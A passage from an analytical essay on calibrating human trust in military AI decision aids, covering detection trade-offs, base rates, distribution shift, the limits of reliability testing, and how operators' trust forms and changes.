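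It can make sense to rely on a machine that is worse than a person if this frees the person for something more important. An operator who has to direct an evacuation by radio might leave the night screen to the aid, even though she knows it is right only 60 percent of the time. This is a good argument against judging reliance by accuracy alone, but a weaker one against calibrated trust, since she needs a realistic idea of the aid's reliability to know what she risks by relying on it.

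Another criticism is that reliability figures depend on agreement about the system's goal, which is reasonable to assume when the task is identifying a tank. But a system that allocates drones across a brigade might move one away from a company under fire because another sector needs it more. The brigade staff may consider this a correct output, while the company commander has lost the drone he was depending on. The National Academies committee expects such conflicts, in which people distrust a system because it acts on information they do not have, not because it performs badly.

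Chiou and Lee, in *Meaningful Control in Human-AI Systems* (a NATO paper whose second author is Jessica R. Lee, not John D.), propose looking at *responsivity*, the ability to anticipate and provide useful responses in varied situations. They argue that giving people information to calibrate their trust will not be enough for people and AI systems to work together well in the long run. Their draft has five criteria:

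- *Ability*: the machine has the resources for the task and gives timely notice when it lacks them.
- *Human-centred*: it anticipates the person's needs and alerts them to signals they have missed.
- *Collaboration*: the division of work is clear, and the machine takes the initiative where that is appropriate.
- *Contextualization*: it monitors its surroundings, feedback and changes in its own capabilities.
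- *Prioritization*: it puts shared goals, such as the commander's, before the local goals of the person using it.

The last criterion complicates the idea that trust should depend on how responsive a system is to its user. When the company commander loses his drone, the system is behaving as the criterion requires. He may have good reason to trust it to serve the brigade, but no reason to expect it to protect his own soldiers in the next hour. Calibrated trust can account for this if the definition of "the right output" specifies whose goal the output serves, which a single accuracy figure leaves out.

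Much of responsivity can also be recorded. A unit can count how often a system warned its users before it reached the limits of its abilities, or how often an alert interrupted them at a bad moment. Trust in these behaviours can then be too high or too low, just like trust in identifications. So responsivity seems to add to what people should calibrate their trust to, rather than replace calibration. But responsivity is much harder to measure. Chiou and Lee knew of no specific instrument for assessing it and were still turning their criteria into one, with support from the Pentagon's AI office. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Lee, 2025) presents related work on measuring trust as something that develops through interaction.

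### Plans, forecasts and questions without a right answer

Calibrated trust needs a record of right and wrong outputs. Pfaff doubts that plans can have such a record, and he has the same doubt about predictions and assessments of enemy intent. He borrows the distinction between puzzles and mysteries from the economists John Kay and Mervyn King. A puzzle, such as where the enemy's tanks are, has a right answer that more data can help to find, while a mystery, such as what the enemy intends, has no objectively correct solution. He thinks validation scores and past reliability are useful for puzzles but not for mysteries.

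Pfaff proposes replacing reliability with *fit*, which describes how well a whole arrangement of people, software and procedures suits its environment. Representational fit means that the arrangement detects the relevant information and presents it accurately and intelligibly, without overloading the staff. Inferential fit means that people and software together produce plausible explanations suited to the context, rather than spurious correlations. Output and adaptive fit means that those explanations support timely decisions and that feedback improves the next round. Commanders would assess all three in every decision cycle and watch for signs that the staff's understanding was drifting away from events. Pfaff argues that the arrangement only has to be good enough for a given mission, place and time, just as a predator does not need to catch all its prey to survive.

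Parts of this area are easier to check than his division suggests. A forecast that the enemy will attack a town within 48 hours can be checked once that time has passed. If a staff records 50 such forecasts, each with a stated probability of 70 percent, it can see whether about 35 came true. Plans also contain checkable claims, such as travel times, fuel consumption and the load a bridge will bear. Trust in a plan can therefore have functional specificity, since an officer might have good reason to trust planning software's fuel estimates but not its choice of where to attack.

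Even so, these checks do not answer Pfaff's main point. When defenders reinforce the town and no attack follows, the forecast may have been wrong, or the reinforcements it prompted may have deterred the enemy. A plan can also be bad even when every estimate in it is correct, and there is no reliability figure for a plan's overall merit that trust could match. Assessing fit at least directs attention to things a commander can observe, such as whether the staff notice when their assumptions fail. But Pfaff's commentary identifies what to assess without giving a scale, so two officers could disagree about the fit of the same headquarters and have no agreed way to settle it.

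Benk and Sokol argue more broadly against trust calibration as a general goal for AI-assisted decisions. They imagine a hiker at a fork in the trail, in fog and with a storm approaching. A decision aid correctly recommends the left path as the shorter one. The hiker follows it, finds no trees to shelter under, slips on the wet ground and suffers a head injury. The advice was right and the trust justified, but the recommendation covered only which path was shorter, and the hiker also needed to consider shelter, waiting or turning back.

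Benk and Sokol identify three assumptions behind calibration: someone can judge whether the output was correct, the standard for judging it stays stable, and the goals and options are settled before the person consults the aid. All three hold in what decision theorists call a *small world*, where people know the possible situations and consequences or could find them out. In a *large world* they cannot, and the aid may change what its user wants, and with it the standard for judging the advice. Benk and Sokol say that researchers often turn large-world problems into small ones so that they can measure trust.

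The vehicle example is a small world because it assumes known accuracies, two possible answers and equally serious errors. The paper does not object to using calibration there, and it says explicitly that trust is not irrelevant. Its criticism applies when a staff treats the choice among three proposed attacks the same way, as though the only open question were how often the software is right. The paper makes a conceptual argument and reports no experiment, so it does not show how often people make this mistake or whether the alternative leads to better decisions.

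Their alternative starts from the fact that following advice is only one way to cope with uncertainty. Drawing on work by Cass Sunstein and Edna Ullmann-Margalit, they classify it as delegation, one of several strategies people choose before making the decision itself. Others include fixed rules, routines and small steps. A commander who receives a machine-generated plan could commit one company before committing the battalion, or send out reconnaissance and wait, without having to estimate how reliable the software is.

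## Why absolute reliability can be neither reached nor proven

Performance trust rests on an expectation that no target detector can meet. A detector that works from imperfect evidence has to trade misses against false alarms, and when targets are rare, even a low rate of false alarms makes most of its alerts wrong. Conditions in war also differ from those in which developers trained and tested the software. Even if a system were perfect, no finite number of tests could prove it. This argument applies only to outputs that someone can mark right or wrong, which excludes many plans and estimates of enemy intent.

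### Trading misses for false alarms

Many detectors give each object a score and raise an alert if the score is above a threshold. *Signal detection theory*, which grew out of work on radar, describes the effect of moving this threshold. In its simplest version, the equal-variance model, the scores of targets and of other objects form two bell curves of the same width. The distance between the two peaks, measured in standard deviations, is the detector's *sensitivity*, written d′.

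Suppose a detector looks for tanks among lorries. The lorries' scores average 0 and the tanks' scores average 3, both with a standard deviation of 1, so d′ is 3. With the threshold at 1.36, the detector finds 95 percent of the tanks and gives a false alarm for about 9 percent of the lorries. An officer who thinks one missed tank in twenty is too many can lower the threshold to 0.67. The detector then finds 99 percent of the tanks but also gives a false alarm for 25 percent of the lorries.

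In general, the false-alarm rate is Φ(Φ⁻¹(H) − d′), where H is the share of targets found and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The table shows this rate for two detectors.

| Targets found | False alarms at d′ = 3 | False alarms at d′ = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.5% | 0.08% |
| 90% | 4.3% | 0.3% |
| 95% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 99% | 25% | 5% |
| 99.9% | 54% | 18% |

The percentages are only illustrative, because real scores rarely form such neat curves, but the trade-off does not depend on the exact figures. Lowering a threshold can add alerts but never remove any, and as long as some lorries score higher than some tanks, no threshold separates the two groups completely.

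The overlap often comes from the evidence, not the software. If a tank and a lorry under camouflage nets produce the same few grey pixels, no model can tell them apart using that image, although an image from a closer drone might show the difference. Probasco and colleagues call some uncertainty *irreducible* and illustrate it with a coin. Many tosses can establish that it lands heads half the time, but the next toss remains as uncertain as before. They think the same is true of questions such as where an enemy will move.

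The right threshold depends on which error does more harm. The crew of a ship under missile attack may accept many false alarms to avoid a single miss, while a staff choosing buildings to bomb has good reason to do the opposite.

### When targets are rare

Suppose an aid examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 20 are targets. It finds 95 percent of the targets and gives a false alarm for 5 percent of the other vehicles, which makes it slightly better than the d′ = 3 detector in the table. It raises 19 correct alerts and 49 false ones (5 percent of 980), so only 19 of its 68 alerts, or 28 percent, are correct.

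This aid classifies 95 percent of all vehicles correctly, yet an operator who gets an alert should expect it to be wrong, because other vehicles outnumber targets by 49 to one. When the aid gives no alert, it is almost always right, since only one of the 932 vehicles without an alert is a target. An operator with calibrated trust would therefore rely much more on the absence of an alert than on an alert.

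If half of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, the same aid would raise 475 correct alerts and 25 false ones, so 95 percent of its alerts would be correct. A trial with equal numbers of targets and other objects can therefore make alerts look far more trustworthy than they will be in the field, even if the detector performs equally well in both settings. About half of the slides in the Fort Sill experiments contained a soldier, a proportion that few patrols would encounter.

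Minimizing total errors does not solve the problem. An aid that never raised an alert would classify 980 of the 1,000 vehicles correctly, which is better than 95 percent, but it would miss every target. If the developers of the d′ = 3 detector chose the threshold that minimized total errors, it would find only 58 percent of the targets, because there are so many other vehicles that a lower threshold would add more false alarms than it would prevent misses. To find 19 of the 20 targets and have 95 percent of its alerts be correct, the aid could raise no more than one false alarm among the 980 other vehicles, which would require a d′ of about 4.7.

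Checking the 68 alerts with a second sensor helps more. If that sensor has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent of the first sensor's, it would confirm about 18 of the 19 targets and only two or three of the 49 false alarms, so almost 90 percent of the confirmed alerts would be right. But a decoy that looks like a missile launcher from one drone may well look like one from the next, and then the second sensor adds much less.

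### Conditions that the test did not include

All these figures assume that the detector's hit and false-alarm rates stay the same, so they hold only for images like those in the test. Machine-learning models are prone to fail when their inputs differ in important ways from their training data, a problem known as *distribution shift*. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings in overhead images. If it were trained on Houston, it would not necessarily work well in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. They add that operators can sometimes, but not always, see a model's performance getting worse.

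In December 2021, Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported Major General Daniel Simpson's description of a test of an experimental US Air Force target-recognition program. The program performed well when it searched for one surface-to-surface missile using a sensor that viewed the ground at an angle. It then had to find several missiles using data from a different sensor, which viewed the ground from almost directly above. Simpson said that it was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" on this second task, while its confidence in its answers was 90 percent.

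The 90 percent was the model's confidence under the new conditions, so the two figures do not show that accuracy fell from 90 percent to 25. Defense One gives no accuracy figure for the old conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the test does not show which change caused the low accuracy. Military Times repeated the figures in 2026 and described the 25 percent as accuracy "in real conditions", but Simpson was talking about a test.

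An experimental program from 2021 is weak evidence of how accurate current models are, but the shortage of data behind its failure is harder to overcome. Simpson blamed the training data, and Missy Cummings, a researcher and former naval aviator, has described how models become brittle when most of their training images come from a single vantage point. A company that develops self-driving cars can photograph pedestrians from every side, but the Air Force cannot do this with Chinese or Russian missiles. Developers increasingly fill the gap with artificial images generated from real ones. These can supply new angles and weather, but presumably not a type of camouflage that their side has never seen.

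Statistical AI systems can produce substantially different outputs after relatively small changes in their inputs, the military ethicist and former officer Joseph Chapa said at a congressional hearing in September 2026, according to Military Times. An enemy has good reason to look for such changes. A decoy that fools a detector once can fool it again until the developers notice. Balis and O'Neill wrote in 2022 that no AI was entirely immune to adversarial behaviour or to errors in its training data.

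Software can also process its inputs correctly and still mislead its users because a record is out of date. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a US strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which draws on a Bloomberg report about an internal Pentagon inquiry, reports that the strike killed 123 children. UN and Iranian officials count at least 168 dead in all. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Satellite images analysed by Amnesty International show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016, but US intelligence databases still listed the site as military.

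An analyst had noticed some of the changes by 2019. According to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike*, the analyst recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Officials told Bloomberg that some staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon has not released its findings, and the reporting does not establish that an AI system picked the school by itself. But if the officials' account is right, testing Maven on current, complete records would have missed the problem, because the correct information was in a database that the targeting process did not use.

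### What a run without failures can show

Suppose that a system fails in a share *p* of cases and that the cases are independent. The chance that it gets through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who want to rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher can ask how many trials would make a clean run unlikely at that rate, for instance no more than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives

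*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*).

To rule out a failure rate of 1 percent, testers need 299 trials without a failure. For 0.1 percent they need 2,995, and for one in a million they need about 3 million. The number of trials is roughly 3 divided by the failure rate *p*. It grows without limit as *p* approaches zero, so no finite test can establish that a system never fails. If one failure occurs, testers need 473 trials in total, with no second failure, to rule out the same 1 percent rate.

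An error rate that seems negligible in the abstract can matter in a large campaign. US forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign, according to a White House count cited in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*. Suppose that each strike had depended on one identification by software. With one error in every 100 identifications, about 130 strikes would have hit the wrong target. With one in 10,000, there would still have been a 73 percent chance of at least one such strike. To have a 95 percent chance of avoiding any, the software would have needed an error rate of about one in 250,000, and testers would have needed some 760,000 trials without a failure to demonstrate that rate.

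The trials must also resemble the system's use. To show that an aid misses fewer than 1 percent of targets, testers need 299 targets, and if only 2 percent of vehicles are targets, they must go through about 15,000 vehicles to find that many. They need separate runs for night, snow and forest if the aid may behave differently in those conditions. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that engineers had no way to calculate a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another.

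They also express the limits of testing more memorably. Suppose a program has run for 1,000 hours without failing and the observer had no prior opinion about it. Under their model, the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing is 1,000 / (1,000 + *t*). It therefore has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000 hours and only a 10 percent chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion hours without failure must either watch a billion such hours or have been nearly convinced of its reliability before the test began.

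*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, gives similar figures for a system with a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy until its first failure would wait more than a million years on average. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years.

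Butler and Finelli describe one exception, which matters for decision aids. A system that receives inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test may be testable even at very low failure rates. A flight-control computer handles ten or more inputs a second, so a test can hardly run faster than actual use. A vehicle detector may get an image only every few minutes, and if it processes each one in a tenth of a second, a test can cover 3 million images in three and a half days.

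Someone also has to know the right answer for each image. If an analyst took a minute per image, 3 million would take 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011), which looks back at an earlier paper by the same pair, notes that faster computers had made very long simulated tests feasible, so the doubts had moved to other questions, such as whether the test set-up and the judging of answers could be trusted. For example, a test with a million simulated tanks is weak evidence of failure rates in war if all of them lack a kind of mud found on real tanks.

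### Repairs, duplicate systems and proofs

Engineers can try to avoid such long tests by repairing each fault they find and extrapolating the improvement. In one case from Butler and Finelli, a program's failure rate fell from 98 percent of inputs to less than 0.08 percent as testers removed the first six bugs. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required level after 23 repairs, but finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first, so each later fault usually takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. A repair can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a neural network carries this risk on a larger scale, because it can change the network's answer to any image, including those the old version got right.

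Another approach is to run several systems and let them vote. If three programs each failed on one input in a million, independently of one another, two of them would fail on the same input only about three times in a trillion. But this figure assumes that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than independence would allow. One reason, according to Littlewood and Strigini, is that some inputs are harder than others, whoever writes the program. Detectors trained on the same few photographs of a missile would probably also fail on the same new images.

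Engineers can sometimes replace testing with mathematical proof. They may be able to prove, for instance, that a system never sends an alert unless two of its modules agree. However, a proof applies to a formal description of the system and its surroundings, and that description may not match the world. Target identification lacks even a suitable description, because nobody can define mathematically every way a hostile tank may look from above at dusk.

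Reliability figures still have some value. Rob Ashmore of Britain's defence laboratory argues that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case (Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*). Littlewood and Strigini likewise reject the common reading that they set a fixed numerical limit in 1993. What testers can claim depends on the system, the evidence and how much testing they can do. A few hundred well-chosen trials can support a claim that a detector misses fewer than one target in a hundred under stated conditions. According to a National Academies study for the US Air Force, users can be expected to ask whether a system with AI does better than it did before, which is easier to test than absolute reliability.

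### Aircraft and nuclear weapons

Civil aviation is the usual example of a complex system that fails extremely rarely. Littlewood and Strigini quote a requirement for airliners of less than one catastrophic failure condition in a billion hours, which still allows some risk. They cite a calculation that a critical system that just met this requirement would have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

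They accept that very reliable products exist, including some with complex software. American telephone switches reportedly kept within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence for this comes from long use of many copies, and testing could not have shown it before the switches went into service. Aviation authorities' guidelines for airliner software set no numerical limit on the probability of software errors, because the available methods could not estimate it with enough confidence. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, also writes that prior testing can put a bound on the rate of unsafe failures, but not one low enough for avionics. Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, called expensive analyses that support claims of very improbable accidents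 "so often wrong".

Engineers reach high reliability partly by keeping designs simple, changing them in small steps and separating safety functions from everything else. British guidance for nuclear power stations, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, did not allow assessors to assume that safety software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so operators had to add separate protection. Armed forces can copy some of these practices, but according to Littlewood and Strigini, military systems often have lower safety requirements than similar civil ones because protection from the enemy depends on sophisticated technology, which conflicts with the simple, conservative designs needed to protect against a system's own faults.

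Aviation also learns from its failures because crashes are hard to overlook. If a targeting aid mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one and a strike destroys it, the staff may record a success. At the September hearing, Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace asked how far the Pentagon was collecting data and verifying the accuracy of its thousands of strikes. Without such checks, years of use do not produce the kind of record that airliners have.

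Nuclear-weapon safety sets an equally strict standard. American design criteria from 1968 limit the chance of accidental nuclear detonation to one in a billion over a weapon's lifetime in normal conditions, and one in a million in an accident such as a fire. The United States has built roughly 70,000 warheads, and none has produced a nuclear explosion by accident. If each warhead counts as one trial, then by the formula for failure-free runs this record supports a rate below about one in 23,000 per weapon. Confidence in the much lower figures has to come from physical reasoning about the design. For example, some components needed for detonation fail in a fire before the parts that isolate the firing circuit do.

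A stored warhead also has a safe state, which is to do nothing. Designers can add locks and breaks in the circuit to keep it there, though these make the weapon somewhat less likely to work when a president orders its use. A detector has no safe state, because it may miss a missile launcher when it gives no alert and may mistake a school bus for one when it does.

### What better models would change

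AI models are improving quickly, so a limit that holds for today's detectors might soon be out of date. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, rates a model by the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) puts that length for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more for a 50 percent success rate and about three hours for 80 percent.

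METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so the first figure is only a lower bound. The tasks mainly involve software, and performance on them does not show how well a model identifies camouflaged vehicles. Even so, requiring 80 percent success instead of 50 percent shortens the task by a factor of at least five. METR fits a logistic curve to such results, and extending the curve through these two points to 99 percent success would give tasks of about four minutes. The data cannot support extrapolating that far, but the calculation illustrates how a system can be very capable and still be far from never failing.

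Better models reduce both misses and false alarms. For a detector set to find 95 percent of targets, raising sensitivity from 3 to 4 cuts the false-alarm rate from 9 percent to 0.9 percent. With 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, about 68 percent of its alerts would then be right, compared with 18 percent before. However, the trade-off between the two errors remains wherever the evidence is ambiguous, and the gain can disappear when targets are rarer. If only two of the 1,000 vehicles were targets, 17 percent of the better detector's alerts would be right.

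Broader training data should also make models less fragile when terrain or sensors change, and software may catch some stale records. Feldstein told the hearing that AI can help verify intelligence and detect changes in imagery. After the Minab strike, Palantir built tools to re-examine the intelligence behind targets and flag inconsistencies, according to a source in the Bloomberg report. Such tools might have detected the school's playground and separate entrances. But they cannot detect a change that no sensor has recorded, and an enemy who learns how a new model works can adapt to that model too.

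Staffs may also be tempted to use better models for harder questions, where people are less able to notice mistakes. Luke Cropsey, whose Air Force office oversees about 50 programmes for a future battle network, favours restricted uses. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, he says operators still have a fairly good idea of what the results of narrow tasks should look like and can check them.

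Progress does not reduce the number of trials needed to demonstrate a given failure rate, because that number does not depend on how advanced the system is. A better model is more likely to pass a given test, but showing that it fails only once in 10,000 cases takes ten times as many trials as showing that it fails only once in 1,000. Frequent updates make testing harder, since testers may have barely finished with one version when the next replaces it. Earlier versions' successes provide some evidence about a new one, but less than its users may think. Under a simple model that Littlewood and Strigini apply to software development methods, an observer with no prior opinion who has seen five successes in a row should put the chance of a sixth at six in seven.

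## How operators form and revise their trust

Operators rarely have hundreds of test results by which to judge a decision aid. Before an operator first uses one, her trust depends on her temperament, her training and what others say about it. Once she is using it, her trust also depends on the outputs she happens to see proved right or wrong. In 2015, Kevin Hoff and Masooda Bashir proposed a three-layer model of trust in automation, which *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk* (Fike, Wang and Bashir, 2026) applies to AI. *Dispositional trust* is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, *situational trust* varies with circumstances such as danger and time pressure, and *learned trust* comes from experience with the system.

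### Before the first use

According to Lee and See, an operator's disposition to trust matters most while the operator knows little about a system. Trusting people can still be careful. In one experiment they cite, people who scored high on a questionnaire about trusting automation detected 53 percent of a system's failures, compared with 19 percent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest, as a possibility to investigate, that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a machine can do.

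Reputation can outweigh what people see for themselves. People usually respond more slowly to warnings after false alarms, but in a 1995 study that Lee and See describe, gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect. People also base trust on roles, as when they trust an engineer they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the job. An officer may similarly trust an aid because a general has approved it. Her trust is then only as well founded as the approval process, which may not have covered the terrain where she is using the aid.

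Training and documents can create trust before there is any record to support it. In experiments by Bonnie Muir and Neville Moray, operators who had read a description of what an automatic controller was for began with strong faith in it. Muir had expected faith to come last, after people had found the machine predictable and then dependable. However, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) repeated the procedure with undergraduates in *Revisiting human-machine trust* and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust, so the order in which these attitudes develop remains uncertain.

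### After a fault

The classic experiments on how trust changes with use took place in a simulated pasteurisation plant, where people could run the equipment by hand or leave it to automatic controllers. John D. Lee and Moray published results from this plant in 1992 and 1994, and Lee's dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), reports four experiments. Operators rated their trust as they worked, while the experimenters introduced faults. A fault lowered trust over several trials. Trust gradually recovered after a temporary fault, but with a permanent fault it kept falling until operators understood the fault and learned to work around it.

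Lee and See say that a first-order differential equation can account for this pattern. In its simplest form,

d*T*/d*t* = (*L* − *T*) / *τ*,

where *T* is trust, *L* is the level at which trust would settle if the machine kept performing as it does now, and *τ* is the time constant, which sets how slowly trust adjusts. Suppose an operator expects an aid to be right 90 percent of the time, a fault cuts its reliability to 60 percent, and her time constant is ten cases. After ten cases she still expects 71 percent. If technicians then repair the fault, she expects only 83 percent after another ten cases. She overtrusts the aid while it is faulty and distrusts it once it works again, even though she is learning from every case.

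This equation treats losses and gains in trust alike, but operators do not. In the 1992 experiment, trust failed to recover fully when reliability improved. Lee and See suggest that this is partly because an operator who distrusts the automatic controller and switches to manual control can no longer see whether it has improved. Two operators with almost the same initial trust can therefore end up with very different levels of trust if one uses the controller and sees it succeed while the other never turns it on. A target detector, unlike a pump controller, displays its frames even if the operator ignores them, so trust in it should recover more easily, provided she learns which frames were right.

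Small faults with unpredictable results have reduced operators' trust more than large, constant ones. An artillery officer can correct for software that always places targets 40 metres too far north, but not for errors of ten metres in a different direction each time. People will also rely on a faulty machine if they know about the fault beforehand. Early experience has a lasting effect, so an aid that starts out unreliable and then improves earns less trust than its later performance justifies.

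### Confidence in oneself

Whether people use a machine depends on how their trust in it compares with their confidence in their own ability. *Does the domain of technology impact user trust* (Pak, McLaughlin and Baldwin, 2016) summarises Lee and Moray's 1994 finding that people often do the task themselves when their self-confidence exceeds their trust. In Lee's second experiment, a statistical model combining trust, self-confidence and each operator's bias explained 61 to 87 percent of the variation in the use of three automatic controllers. Trust and self-confidence alone would presumably explain less, because the bias terms contributed to those figures.

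Other experiments had similar results. Drivers using a navigation aid lost more trust in it after its errors, and relied on it less, in a city they knew than in an unfamiliar one. In another experiment that Lee and See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in an automated system whose performance was based on their own and was exactly as good. A commander's praise for an aid may therefore not get staff to use it more if the obstacle is their confidence in their own ability.

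In Lee's fourth experiment, operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Monitoring can correct their distrust, as long as they leave the automation running and keep watching it. Operators with high trust check it less, so they have less opportunity to correct their trust.

### False alarms and misses

An operator learns how often an alerting system's alerts are correct and how often its silence is. She comes to doubt its alerts after false alarms and its silence after misses. Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, combined published studies of how people respond to such systems. People acted on alerts without checking more often when a larger share of the alerts were correct, and they accepted silence more often when it was more reliable. They also checked less as accuracy rose. Checking seemed to depend more on the accuracy of silence than on that of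 alerts, although the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

When targets are rare, as in the earlier example of 20 targets among 1,000 vehicles, an operator who learns from experience will come to doubt the detector's alerts but trust it when it does not flag a vehicle. She is right on both counts, but if she ignores the alerts altogether, she will miss all 20 targets, when checking the 68 flagged vehicles would have found 19 of them.

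The evidence is less clear on whether false alarms or misses harm performance more. *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), collected experiments that compared people working with and without an aid. It expressed each difference in standard deviations, with 0.8 counting as large. In a flight simulation, an aid that was right 60 percent of the time and never missed anything, but raised many false alarms, worsened performance by more than two standard deviations. An equally reliable aid that missed 80 percent of events but never raised a false alarm had no statistically significant effect. In a drone simulation, however, aids that were right 64 percent of the time did about equal harm whether they were prone to false alarms or to misses. All these figures come from experiments in which people were also doing other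 tasks. The large effect in the flight simulation may be because false alarms interrupt the other task and misses do not.

### Is an aid below 70 percent worse than none?

In 2007 Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon estimated how reliable an aid must be to help. They took 35 comparisons from 16 studies and gave each a positive score if people did significantly better with the aid, a negative score if they did significantly worse, and zero if neither. A straight line fitted to the scores crossed zero at a reliability of 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 63 to 77. Below that point, an aid was more likely to make performance worse than better.

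Rein and colleagues checked this estimate because the FAA wanted to know whether its software for predicting conflicts between aircraft was good enough to show to more controllers. They dropped seven of the studies, mostly because they lacked a usable comparison with unaided work, and added three others. They also measured each study's result by effect size instead of a score. Their fitted line crossed zero, where the aid neither helped nor hurt performance, at 65 percent reliability. This was close to the earlier figure, but the confidence interval ran from 39 to 72 percent, and reliability explained only about a quarter of the variation between results.

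Their other findings weaken the estimate further. People did worse with an aid in only two of the 12 studies, which came from one research group and used very similar tasks. Without those two, the data would have had no crossing point to estimate. Aids with similar reliability also had very different effects. One that was right 67 percent of the time greatly improved performance in an artificial search task, while one that was right 80 percent of the time gave no benefit in the drone simulation. In a combat-identification task with students, an aid that was 88 percent reliable gave a large, statistically significant benefit, and one that was 75 percent reliable gave a smaller benefit that was not significant.

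Measured reliability also depends on which cases the researchers count. The FAA's software scored above 65 percent if every pair of aircraft it correctly ignored counted as a success, and below 65 percent if none did. The problem is worse when targets are rare, because a useless aid that never raises an alert can score far above any of these thresholds.

*Decision-making efficiency with aided information* still puts the reliability threshold at 70 to 75 percent and says that people often choose to rely on flawed automation to save effort for other tasks. That reliance can make an aid worse than none, since someone who ignored its advice would lose little except the time spent looking at it. *Transparent systems, opaque results* reports that people generally depend more on an aid as its reliability rises, but by less than the improvement warrants. In *Benchmarking Automation-Aided Signal Detection*,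 people made poor use even of a fairly sensitive aid and combined its judgements with their own much less efficiently than pairs of people combined theirs. These results suggest a lack of resolution, in that people depend too much on poor aids and too little on good ones.

### After seeing an algorithm err

Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named algorithm aversion in 2015. In their experiments, civilians made forecasts, such as how well business students would do based on their application data. They then chose whether a statistical model's forecasts or a person's would determine their bonus. People who had seen the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, chose it less often than people who had not, even though it outperformed the human forecasters. Their better information about the model thus led to worse choices. One possible reason is the expectation, described earlier,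 that machines should be perfect.

Later research qualifies this finding. Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust*, cite earlier work in which people were more willing to use an imperfect system if they could correct its errors. But correction did not help in their first experiment, in which 107 people reviewed three rounds of 30 images from a simulated face detector. Some participants only marked each result as right or wrong, while others also redrew the frames around faces. The detector was right 80 percent of the time in every round, yet participants rated it less accurate after the third round than after the first. Those who redrew the frames were more likely to think it had got worse. The researchers also state in the abstract that giving feedback lowered trust, but they found no significant difference in trust between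 the groups in the first experiment.

The result reversed when the software sorted textbook passages by subject and highlighted the words that had influenced it. Participants thought its accuracy improved, although it was again constant. Honeycutt and colleagues suggest that the results differed because some errors are more obvious than others. Anyone can see that a frame is not around a face, but people can disagree about which words matter most. If this holds for military aids, a detector that marks a haystack as a tank will lose trust faster than planning software that makes an equally serious mistake in its reasoning.

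People may also keep relying on a system after they come to trust it less. Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice under risk and found only one, by Klingbeil and colleagues in 2024, that deliberately showed users the AI's errors. Trust fell modestly in that study, and reliance fell less. The apparent conflict with Dietvorst's result may come from a difference in the decisions participants made. Dietvorst's participants had to choose one forecaster for all the forecasts that counted towards their bonus. Someone who receives advice case by case can keep following it while feeling less sure of it, and following it is often less work than finding an alternative. One experiment cannot show how often this happens, especially among soldiers.

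### From one component to another

When one part of a system fails, operators have to decide whether to distrust the rest. In the pasteurisation plant, a fault in one automatic controller did not lower trust in similar controllers that worked independently. But Muir and Moray found that distrust spread between two functions of the same component. Lee and See conclude that operators can trust some controllers and not others, but that how finely they distinguish between them depends on what they can see and what they are trying to do.

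Whether an operator should extend distrust from one component to others depends on the cause of the fault. A pilot might supervise four drones, one of which keeps reporting lorries as missile launchers. If that drone has a scratched lens, she should go on trusting the other three. If all four run the same recognition software and the lorries have an unfamiliar kind of cover, the other three will make the same mistake with such lorries, so she should doubt them before it happens. The reports on her screen may look identical in both cases. The plant's operators could tell one controller from another, but a staff officer looking at a map that merges several sources may not know which component produced a symbol.

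### A memory model of a drone operator

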